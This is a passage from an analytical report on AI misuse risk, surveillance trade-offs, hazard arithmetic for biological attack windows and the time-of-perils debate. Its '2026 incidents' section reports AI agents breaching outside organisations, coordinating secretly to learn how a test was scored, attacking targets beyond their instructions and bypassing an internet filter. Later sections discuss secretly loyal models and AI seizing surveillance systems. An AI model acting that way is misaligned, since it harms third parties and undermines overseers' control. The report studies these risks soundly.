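Buterin is least comfortable with the step in which safety-minded people control most of the computing power. He thinks defence becomes unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, and that a single dominant AI would leave no remedy if it turned out to be misaligned. He therefore wants capable AI to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power.

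The opposite view is that a balance of power does not help if any one participant can destroy everything. A commenter on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes that nonproliferation or a benevolent takeover is probably the only strategy that can last.

The disagreement depends on the cost ratio in the earlier table. If protection costs about as much as attack, Buterin is right, because spreading AI widely adds many more defenders than attackers. If protection costs thousands of times as much, each extra person with the capability adds more risk than safety. The ratio probably differs between software and biology, so one can consistently welcome open models for finding bugs and oppose them for designing viruses. This position is difficult to apply in practice because a single general model may do both.

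### Watching everyone

Bostrom's version of preventive policing is the extreme case of the last step. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a more advanced version of the ankle tags that some countries use instead of prison. It carries cameras and microphones, and software interprets the encrypted recordings as they arrive. The software passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send a response team in time to interrupt an attack. Bostrom presents this as a capability the world might need if it becomes vulnerable enough, and he acknowledges how badly a government could abuse it.

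Until recently, such a system would have needed too many staff to be feasible. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees for 16 million people, and at that ratio the world would need 45 million. AI removes much of the need for staff. Schneier (2026), in *June 2026 Archives*, discusses software that lets officials search video by describing behaviour, which one European official called "the holy grail of surveillance". Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which computers made cheap by recording where everyone goes, from spying, which AI makes cheap by working out what people are doing.

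Recognising ordinary behaviour is much easier than finding one mass murderer among 8 billion people. Suppose that one person in a million belongs to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual and that one in a hundred of those attempts mass murder each year, making 80 attempts a year. If the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 each day, officers will see 800,000 false alarms a day, or about 3.7 million for each real attempt. If it flags one in a million, they will see 8,000 a day, which a large agency could investigate.

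The system would also have to stop nearly every attempt. If it stopped 99 per cent of those 80 attempts and every attempt it missed succeeded, the chance of at least one disaster would be 55 per cent a year. To get that below 1 per cent, it would have to stop 99.987 per cent. Many attempts would fail without police intervention, so the real requirement is lower, but still far stricter than for ordinary crime. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that keeping dangerous AI under control poses a related problem, because more powerful AI needs more reliable safeguards and there are limits to how reliable safeguards can get.

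Attackers could move to a country that refused to join, and no tag would detect what an AI model worked out on a private computer. The policing Bostrom proposes therefore depends on his other remedy, global governance.

### Limits on the watchers

Several designs aim to keep the safety benefits of monitoring while preventing its abuse. In Bostrom's scenario, the software blurs intimate images, and both machines and people monitor the officers. Forethought describes "structured transparency", in which an AI answers one permitted question, such as whether a factory is making weapons, and reveals nothing else. In 2024, Anthropic built a similar system, Clio, to study how people use its models. An AI summarises and groups conversations so that staff see patterns instead of individual chats.

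Cryptography can enforce some of these limits without relying on anyone's good behaviour. A laboratory could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its DNA order matched nothing on a list of dangerous sequences, and an inspector could check the proof without seeing the order. Buterin combines such proofs with differential privacy, which adds random noise to people's data. Suppose each person's virus sensor reports the truth half the time and otherwise answers yes or no at random. If 4 per cent of people are infected, about 27 per cent of the sensors will report yes. An official who knows the method can subtract the 25 points that come from chance and double the remaining two to get the infection rate of 4 per cent, without learning whether any particular person is infected.

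Differential privacy works well for tracking outbreaks but badly for policing, because it makes any one person's data almost irrelevant to the result, and a hunt for a single bomb-maker needs that person's data. Designers of a policing system can instead divide control over access, for example by encrypting every recording so that opening it requires keys from three of five independent bodies. That protects people only as long as the five stay independent, and a government that controls the courts, the police and parliament may control all the keys.

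Monitoring materials instead of people is less intrusive and probably more achievable. An agency that checks orders for synthetic DNA deals with a small number of customers, and it can resolve a false alarm with a phone call. Buterin prefers strengthening defenses ("armor the sheep") to hunting down attackers, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect.

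### Design is fast and installation is slow

Suppose a new defence needs six months of research and twelve months of manufacturing and installation. An AI that did the research instantly would cut the total from 18 months to 12. With an adaptation buffer of 4 to 7 months, the window would shrink from 11–14 months to 5–8 months. A more capable AI would not shorten it further unless it also sped up manufacturing or installation.

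Attackers also have to do physical work, but less of it than defenders, so AI could widen the gap between them for several years before robots or automated factories narrowed it. Forethought's advice to remove the non-technical obstacles early makes most sense here, because a contract with a mask factory, or a rule that lets a regulator approve a prototype vaccine, takes years to arrange and does not need advanced AI.

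### The 2026 incidents

The plan also requires AI that stays within its overseers' limits, and in 2026 the leading developers found that their own agents did not always do so. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test was scored.

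At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during security tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. People share the blame because the tests were misconfigured.

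In September, AISI reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

None of this shows that the models were hostile to people. Researchers were testing hacking, which rewards finding a way in, and the companies published the results. But a defensive AI would have the same skills and much wider access, and its overseers would rely on it to stay within bounds. The Hugging Face case also shows that oversight can be slow, since OpenAI identified its own agents a week after the attack ended. The Astra result is a reason not to assume that more capable models will follow their instructions better, although one pair of models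 in a simulation can't establish a trend.

A defence built on the most advanced AI would also stop whenever its developer had to switch that AI off. After an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That was sensible for a company selling software, but if hospitals and power grids had depended on those models to repel attackers, OpenAI would have had to choose between running an AI it did not trust and leaving them unprotected. Defenders could reduce this problem by using models from several developers or keeping older systems in reserve.

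### If the guardians are the attackers

Perfect alignment would not settle whose intentions the AI serves. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought paper, that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but that a leader with enough loyal AI would not need them. They also warn that someone could secretly train a widely used model to favour one person, and that a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself. They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties and share strong capabilities among several institutions.

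These measures sacrifice some of a single guardian's effectiveness. An AI that refuses unlawful orders can't suppress an attacker by unlawful means, and institutions that share a capability can block one another in an emergency. That loss seems worth accepting, because a coup by the guardians would itself be a catastrophic misuse of AI, and nobody else would be strong enough to reverse it.

A system able to stop every attack could also disable other states' weapons, so a government that saw a rival building one would have a reason to strike first, before seeing how well its safeguards worked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival's project that comes close to dominance, and think this threat could deter such projects. If they are right, a single state is unlikely to gain such a system peacefully, and a coalition building one would have to include the main rivals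 from the beginning.

A guardian AI that did emerge would be hard to retire, because shutting it down while the weapons were still easy to make would bring back every misuse risk it had been suppressing. Buterin says it is not clear how humanity could ever stop depending on the continued alignment of one superintelligent mind.

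## How much risk a temporary window adds up to

If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one over a century is about 63 per cent. The chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 99 per cent, so the chance of getting through all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance over the century is less than 100 per cent because the first catastrophe can happen in a given year only if the world has reached that year without one.

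When the hazard rate changes over time, we can add up the yearly rates to get a total called the cumulative hazard, and then convert that total into a probability:

**P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫h dt)**

Here h is the hazard rate, the integral adds it up from now until year T, and exp(−x) means e^(−x). When the cumulative hazard is small, the probability is nearly equal to it, so 0.05 gives 4.9 per cent, but a cumulative hazard of 1.5 gives only 78 per cent. Economists who study misaligned AI use the same conversion. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a hazard of 1 per cent a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and gives an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe.

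### Starting rates for a biological attack

The best-known estimates of AI's effect on biological risk come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. TIME reports that they answered between December 2024 and February 2025.

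| Condition | Median expert's yearly chance |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The estimated risk is 0.4 per cent with the safeguards and 1.25 per cent without them, though press reports often give the starting figure as 1.5 per cent. The safeguards include keeping the weights of frontier models private, which gets harder with each open-weight release.

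Most of the forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had passed it by April 2025. Taken literally, their forecasts put the risk at 1.5 per cent now, though a later survey by the same institute produced a lower estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results of the laboratory trial of AI help for novices and the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028, with the definition widened to include outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate for the outbreak was again 0.3 per cent. It fell to 0.2 per cent among the 65 who answered again after learning that AI had given the novices no detectable advantage. Perhaps forecasters had come to think that passing a written test matters less than the first group had supposed.

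The forecasters still expected better AI to raise the risk. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, their median estimate of the chance would be 0.7 per cent. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3 per cent. Their estimates also varied widely. In the first round, a quarter put the chance at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more.

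These events are far short of extinction. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000, fewer than seasonal flu kills in most years. Parry and colleagues also count laboratory accidents, so the cause need not be misuse. Estimates for extinction are much lower. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) uses an earlier forecasting tournament to estimate the yearly chance that new biotechnology ends humanity during a dangerous period. The estimate is 0.023 per cent based on the experts' answers and 0.00016 per cent based on the generalists'.

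### One window, added up

Suppose the hazard starts at a peak p of 1.5 per cent a year and falls towards a residual level f of 0.3 per cent, with the gap between them halving every five years:

**h(t) = f + (p − f) × 2^(−t/5)**

The rate is 0.9 per cent after five years, 0.6 after ten and about 0.4 after twenty. The starting rate and the rate without stronger AI come from the 2025 study. The five-year halving is invented, and so is the assumption that defences eventually return the risk to its level without stronger AI.

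The residual part of the cumulative hazard is 0.3 per cent times the number of years. Over the whole window, the extra part adds as much hazard as about 7.2 years (5 / ln 2) at the initial gap of 1.2 per cent. After 20 years, 15/16 of that extra hazard has built up.

- **Over 20 years:** 20 × 0.3% + 15/16 × 8.7% = 6.0% + 8.1% = 14.1%, which converts to a 13 per cent chance.
- **Over 100 years:** 100 × 0.3% + 8.7% = 38.7%, which converts to a 32 per cent chance.

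Changing one assumption at a time gives the other rows below.

| Path | 20 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 1.5%, residual 0.3%, gap halves every 5 years | 13% | 32% |
| The window never closes, so the rate stays at 1.5% | 26% | 78% |
| Peak halved to 0.75% | 9% | 28% |
| Gap halves every 2.5 years | 10% | 29% |
| Residual halved to 0.15% | 11% | 22% |
| Residual cut to 0.03% | 10% | 13% |

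Over 20 years, halving the peak or closing the window twice as fast helps more than halving the residual rate. Over a century, halving the residual rate helps more, because the window's extra hazard stops accumulating while the residual hazard keeps adding up. In the first row, the accumulated residual hazard overtakes the accumulated extra hazard after about 28 years. A government that judged its success by whether the emergency had ended could therefore miss most of the century's risk.

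The lower figures from the later survey give a similar pattern. With a peak of 0.7 per cent and a residual rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance is 7 per cent over 20 years and 21 per cent over 100.

### When the window keeps reopening

If a new capability sends the hazard back to its peak of 1.5 per cent every ten years, each decade adds 3.0 per cent of residual hazard plus 6.5 per cent, which is three-quarters of the 8.7 per cent. Ten decades add up to about 95 per cent, which converts to a 61 per cent chance over the century. The chance would be 51 per cent if the hazard returned to its peak every 20 years, and 69 per cent if it did so every five.

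Lowering the residual rate barely helps if a new window opens every decade, because the hazard never stays low for long. Cutting the rate to 0.03 per cent reduces the century's chance only from 61 to 56 per cent, compared with a fall from 32 to 13 per cent when there is one window. With repeated windows, the better investments are defences that work against several generations of attack, such as clean indoor air, or measures that make new capabilities arrive less often.

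### What a year's delay buys

The table compares a year's delay with faster defence, starting from the first path above. It gives an extra decimal place because the differences are small.

| Change | 20 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 32.1% |
| Window opens a year later, and defence work also starts a year later | 13.1% | 32.1% |
| Window opens a year later, and defence work keeps to its old schedule | 12.2% | 31.3% |
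| Window opens on time, and defence work starts a year earlier | 12.2% | 31.3% |
| Gap halves every four years instead of five | 11.9% | 30.9% |

If nobody starts work on defences until the danger is visible, postponing the window only moves the same risk to later years. If work continues during the delay, the world avoids the most dangerous year of the window, which cuts cumulative hazard by about 1.1 points. Starting defences a year earlier gives the same reduction over a century, because the risk depends on how far the defences have progressed by the time attackers have the capability. Speeding up the whole defence programme by a fifth reduces the hazard more than either.

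A one-year delay can remove at most one year's extra risk. Over a century, permanently cutting the residual rate by only 4 per cent, from 0.3 to 0.288 per cent, would do as much good, though someone would have to maintain that cut for all 100 years.

Delay also adds risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, and step risk, which comes with a particular advance however slowly people make it. Much of the risk from misuse is state risk, because every year in which people can get a weapon gives attackers another year to use it. Holding back the next AI model does not reduce the risk from models already in circulation.

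*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses the trade-off in delaying AI development in general. Each month of delay reduces the hazard still ahead by some percentage but adds a month of exposure at the current level. Suppose existing models carry an extra risk of 0.5 per cent a year, and the next generation would add 10 per cent of cumulative hazard before defences caught up. If a year's work cuts that hazard by 13 per cent, as it would if the hazard halved every five years, a year's delay removes 1.3 percentage points of risk and adds 0.5. If the work cuts it by only 4 per cent, the delay removes 0.4 points and still adds 0.5, so it does slightly more harm than good.

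The value of delay depends on how productive defence work is, and nobody has measured that. Gan reaches the same conclusion about safety research on misaligned AI, where a strict limit on danger causes little delay if research is productive but could cause years of delay if it is not.

Extra delay may also bring diminishing returns. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models when to release open weights, treating the time that selected defenders need to deploy a new tool as random. If they need a year on average, they have a 39 per cent chance of finishing within six months, 63 per cent within a year and 86 per cent within two. The first year of delay therefore adds 63 percentage points to their chance of finishing, and the second adds 23. The model also includes a fixed penalty for each year of delay and the harm that happens before release.

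Clancy estimates the effects of a much broader delay, a one-year pause of all science, which would postpone dangerous biotechnology but also reduce people's income and health. In his simplest version, the pause is worthwhile only if the new dangers would add more than about 0.2 percentage points to everyone's yearly risk of death. The forecasts he uses imply about 0.002 to 0.04 percentage points, so the pause is not worthwhile unless one puts great weight on the future that extinction would destroy. Delaying only one dangerous capability would sacrifice far fewer benefits.

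He also gives an argument for going faster. If scientific progress both opens the window and closes it, speeding everything up shortens the time spent in danger. In the first path above, doubling the speed would cut the extra hazard from 8.7 to 4.3 per cent. That works only if defences speed up as much as attacks, and the trials, factories and building work that defences need probably wouldn't.

### Whether forecasters expect the risk to fall

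The five-year halving is the weakest number in these examples. If the gap took ten years to halve, the chance would be 17 per cent over 20 years and 38 per cent over 100. We can partly check the halving time against forecasts that cover several dates by working out the yearly rate they imply for each period.

The table uses Clancy's figures for an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity, and medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. The survey covered all AI-related catastrophes that kill more than 10 per cent of humanity, including any caused by misaligned AI. Its yearly rates were calculated for this report from the cumulative chances.

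| Forecast | Until 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic, biosecurity experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pandemic, generalist forecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| AI catastrophe, experts, slow AI progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| AI catastrophe, experts, rapid AI progress | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The figures in all four rows are lower after 2050 than in the two decades before, which fits the idea of a temporary window. Clancy calls his evidence weak, since there were only 14 biosecurity experts and most of the changes are smaller than the disagreement among forecasters. Part of the drop in the experts' rate also comes from their expectation that AI will have transformed or ended the world by then. When Clancy tries to remove that effect, their rate falls by less, from 0.41 to 0.13 per cent.

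Another reason for caution is that a forecaster's implied rate can fall even if she thinks the window will never close. Suppose she gives a 10 per cent chance that engineered pandemics have a hazard of 7 per cent a year from the start of 2029, forever, and a 90 per cent chance that they never happen. Her chance of a pandemic is then 1.3 per cent by the end of 2030, 7.9 per cent by the end of 2050 and 9.9 per cent by the end of 2100. The biosecurity experts' medians were similar, at 1.2, 8 and 10.25 per cent.

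Neither of her worlds becomes safer over time. Her implied rate falls after 2050 because, if no pandemic has happened by then, she is probably living in the safe one. The experts may have reasoned quite differently, but we can't tell from their numbers alone whether they expected defences to work.

### Combining rival models and several threats

The same problem arises when we average over models. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the window closes to a residual rate of 0.03 per cent and that it never closes. The risk over the century is 13 per cent in the first case and 78 per cent in the second, which averages to 45 per cent. If she averages the hazard rates first and then converts them, she gets 56 per cent. This is too high because averaging the rates treats every year as moderately dangerous, when she thinks the whole century is either fairly safe or very dangerous.

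She also can't decide what to do from the average alone. If the 45 per cent chance came from one well-understood model, she would mainly need protection. Because it is an average over different models, evidence about which one is right would be very valuable, such as whether a repeat of the novice trial with newer AI finds a large effect.

Adding up different threats is harder, because the total depends on whether they are independent. If five kinds of attack each have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 67 per cent. If they all depend on the same thing, such as whether a very capable open-weight model appears before defences are ready, the chance could be as low as 20 per cent.

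That lower figure is less comforting than it looks, because dependence makes it more likely that all the threats happen. The chance that all five happen is about 1 in 3,000 if they are independent, but 20 per cent if they are fully dependent, since then either all of them happen or none does. A country that could recover from a pandemic or a long power cut might not recover from both at once, and even careful estimates of the yearly rate of each threat leave out that danger.

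## The time-of-perils hypothesis

The time-of-perils hypothesis holds that existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what it could have achieved, is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. It covers risk from every source, including asteroids, nuclear war and misaligned AI, so it is a much broader claim than the forecast that AI misuse will peak and fall. The rate of risk that remains after the fall matters more the further ahead we look, and some philosophers who study existential risk look millions of years ahead.

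### From Sagan to Ord

The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined many planets where intelligent creatures discover science and soon become able to destroy themselves. Some set limits on what they do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought the danger arises because a species gains power faster than it gains wisdom.

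The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why so much might depend on the outcome. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone, and he thought the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period.

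In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He attributed about 10 percentage points of this to misaligned AI and about 3 to engineered pandemics, but put all natural risks together at one in 10,000. By these estimates, nearly all the danger comes from things people have recently learned to do or soon will.

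Many people who accept such estimates conclude that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than causes such as reducing poverty. They argue that humanity's future could be so long that even a slightly better chance of reaching it outweighs almost anything else. They usually assume that a higher risk makes the case stronger.

### Why high risk is not enough

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that a higher existential risk often weakens the case for reducing it. He made the argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and revised it for a philosophy journal as *High risk, low reward*. Vanderbilt announced the revised paper in *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023).

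He starts with a simple model that Ord devised. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r**

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth this century plus the expected future after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The value of the cut is therefore:

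**f × r × v/r = f × v**

If the risk to humanity's survival is the same in every century, the value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high it is. Cutting it from 20 to 10 per cent is worth half a century of human life, and so is cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent. A high risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also means that humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this century. Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

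Thorstad then changes the assumptions to see whether high risk can support a larger value. If the cut is measured in percentage points, it is worth less as the risk rises. A cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.5 centuries if the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 0.005 centuries if it is 20 per cent. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, which nobody knows how to do, is worth about 0.56 centuries at a starting risk of 20 per cent.

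He also lets the value of each century grow, since later centuries may have more people living better lives. If the nth century is worth n² times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 centuries like ours when the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, but only 4.5 when it is 20 per cent. Growth therefore makes the future much more valuable only if humanity is likely to survive into those later centuries.

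### A short peril followed by a long safety

The time-of-perils hypothesis avoids this problem because risk does not stay high. Let the dangerous period last N centuries, with risk r in each, and let the risk afterwards be a much lower r′. The safe future is worth v(1 − r′)/r′, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth:

**f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − r′)/r′**

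The first part is never worth more than one century. The second part is the extra chance of reaching the safe future multiplied by what that future is worth. The table gives the total, in centuries of human life, for cutting risk by one tenth when the risk during the peril is 20 per cent per century.

| Risk per century after the peril | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
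|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Without any fall in risk, the same cut is worth 0.1 centuries. (Thorstad's text attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula gives 160 only at 0.01 per cent.)

Thorstad compares a long period of peril to facing a 20 per cent chance of dying every day for a year. Someone who faced that risk only for a weekend would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving and good reason to try to improve it, but over a year they would almost certainly die, so it would make more sense to enjoy the time left.

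He concludes that it is hard to assign a very high value to reducing risk if the perilous period lasts close to 50 centuries or the risk after it is close to 1 per cent. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Riley Harris gives these figures as the limits of the hypothesis. The limits are generous, since a cut in risk is worth only 1.6 centuries when the later risk is 1 per cent, even if the perilous period ends after two centuries.

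Truly astronomical values depend on much more. In a later essay, *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad lists four claims that often lie behind them:

- Existential risk is now very high, for example 10 to 20 per cent this century.
- It will drop quickly within a few centuries.
- It will drop by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years.

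### Wisdom, growth and space settlement

People who think risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising. Anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain why, and Thorstad examines three explanations.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to a young person who can still acquire patience, prudence and a sense of unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a huge fall in risk. A united world government, for example, would protect more people than any national government does. But India and China each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so uniting either with everyone else would multiply the importance of safety to those in charge by less than seven. Thorstad allows for a factor of 20, far short of 10,000.

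This comparison is loose, because a government that cares 20 times as much about a danger won't necessarily reduce it 20-fold. It might nearly eliminate a danger that is cheap to remove and barely reduce one that is expensive to remove. Thorstad's doubts about government patience are more convincing. Governments could represent future generations better, for instance by appointing commissioners to protect them, but voters would probably reject a government far more patient than themselves.

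The economic explanation is more precise. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed it in 2020 and later developed it with the economist Philip Trammell. In the 2020 version, some workers produce things people consume and others produce safety. If C is consumption and H is the output of safety work, existential risk at any time is:

**risk = δ × Cᵋ / Hᵝ**

Here δ, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are both 1, doubling consumption while quadrupling safety output halves the risk.

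As a society gets richer, extra consumption adds less to people's lives, and they have more to lose if everyone dies. It therefore becomes worthwhile to move workers from making consumer goods to making the world safer. Aschenbrenner proves that risk can rise for a while and then fall towards zero, leaving a real chance that humanity survives for billions of years. This happens if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks fast enough, and if consumption does not raise risk much faster than safety work lowers it. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have looked for one in pollution.

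Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has several objections. In the 2020 model, consumption creates the risk, whereas people who worry about engineered pandemics blame advances in biology. Adding workers may also not make people safe without new technology, which can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could push one towards Earth, which is why Ord thinks such research would be a bad idea.

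The later work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell starts from risks that technologies create, which answers part of the first objection, but it still relies on good policy to reduce the risk. Thorstad doubts that societies will choose so well, because each country pays the full cost of its safety work while the benefits go to everyone. California, one of the richest places in the world, neglected its emergency medical reserve, which supports his view.

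Space settlement is the third explanation. Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to settle other worlds, since a disaster on one planet would then spare the rest. Thorstad agrees that this would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but on Ord's figures these are a tiny part of the risk. Thorstad thinks anyone able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars too.

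That may underestimate a Martian settlement, where people would live behind airlocks and could turn ships away once they heard of an outbreak. But they would have to survive without supplies from Earth, possibly forever. An attacker could also release a pathogen with no early symptoms and wait for it to reach them. Settlements around distant stars would be much safer, but Thorstad expects them to take many millennia, and a period of peril that long would probably kill everyone first.

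### Shulman's reasons for expecting safety

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on existential risk, thinks the yearly risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. His reasons go well beyond the three that Thorstad examines:

- Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation everywhere will protect them from biological attack.
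- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to survive its effects on the climate.
- Local factories will be able to make most things, so economies can recover from disruption.
- Settlements in space will survive disasters on Earth.
- Aligned AI will block misaligned AI, among other threats.
- Advanced technology will make policies stable, for instance through AI police that enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

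The second reason bears most directly on misuse, and Shulman's timescale makes it much more plausible. Fitting most buildings with clean air could take decades. That delay would be disastrous if the weapons arrive in 2028, but it matters little in a forecast about the next few centuries. The last reason is the most important for the hypothesis and the hardest to believe. Something has to keep risk low indefinitely, because the other defences could fail as new weapons appear. A permanent AI police force would have to stay aligned and resist capture throughout.

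Shulman also argues that people don't need to be confident about any of this. He thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a stable, safe state. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that risk falls at once to 0.01 per cent per century and a 50 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent. Humanity can expect almost 10,000 more centuries in the first case and four in the second. The average is about 5,000, half of what humanity could expect if the fall in risk were certain.

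The average risk also falls over time, as it did for the forecaster with two possible worlds. Neither case changes, but anyone still alive after 100 centuries would almost certainly be in the safe case. Shulman cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates over long periods for the same reason. Constant high risk is therefore a poor model of the far future, but this argument does not make the safe case any more likely today.

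### How small a probability is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell makes a similar argument against Thorstad. He writes that even a 1 per cent chance that an enormous future is at stake makes the stakes high on average. In the table above, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the peril lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of that is worth 1.6 centuries, 16 times what the cut is worth if risk never falls. The hypothesis accounts for most of the cut's expected value unless its probability is below about 1 in 1,600.

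If the later risk is a thousand times lower, the corresponding figure is about 1 in 1.6 million. But a claim that humanity will be safe for a billion years deserves less confidence than a claim that it will be safe for a million, so a longer safe future does not automatically have a higher expected value.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He argues that people can invent any number of high-stakes futures, most of which deserve almost no credence. For example, he would assign a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He thinks it is not obvious that the four claims behind the strong version of the hypothesis have a joint probability near 1 per cent, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵.

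He also warns against using the gambit repeatedly. Suppose reducing existential risk looks a million times better than the best ordinary charity. Doubts about the time of perils might divide that advantage by 100, doubts about whether money can reduce the risk by another 100, and moral doubts by 1,000. Reducing existential risk would then look only a tenth as good as the charity.

Yetter-Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used 1 per cent to illustrate how expected value works, not to argue for that figure. He objected that Thorstad found the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive and then treated it as unimportant. In the 2022 paper, Thorstad does call the hypothesis "probably false" and then immediately doubt that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important.

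Yetter-Chappell is right that "probably false" does not settle the matter, and Thorstad is right that someone still has to argue for a particular probability. But the carols are a poor comparison, because people want to survive and will keep working towards a safer world, while nobody is working towards compulsory carols. Of the four claims, this gives most support to an eventual drop in risk and least to the drop lasting a million years without exception.

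### Eighteen premises about AI

Thorstad leaves out the idea that AI could end the time of perils because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. Readers of Harris's summary objected that AI is the main reason many people believe the hypothesis.

A report by David Bernard for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, breaks the case for that version into 18 premises in four groups: existential risk is high now, aligned AI can reduce it to a very low level and keep it there, the future will be large and good, and morality gives great weight to future lives. One premise is that no terrorist or other bad actor ever controls an AI that faithfully follows its users' intentions, and another is that there are no unknown dangers.

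Bernard also describes ways things could go wrong after a good start. AI might make people richer without making them safer. It might help people invent new weapons faster than anyone can manage them. Humanity might survive one time of perils with AI's help and then die in another.

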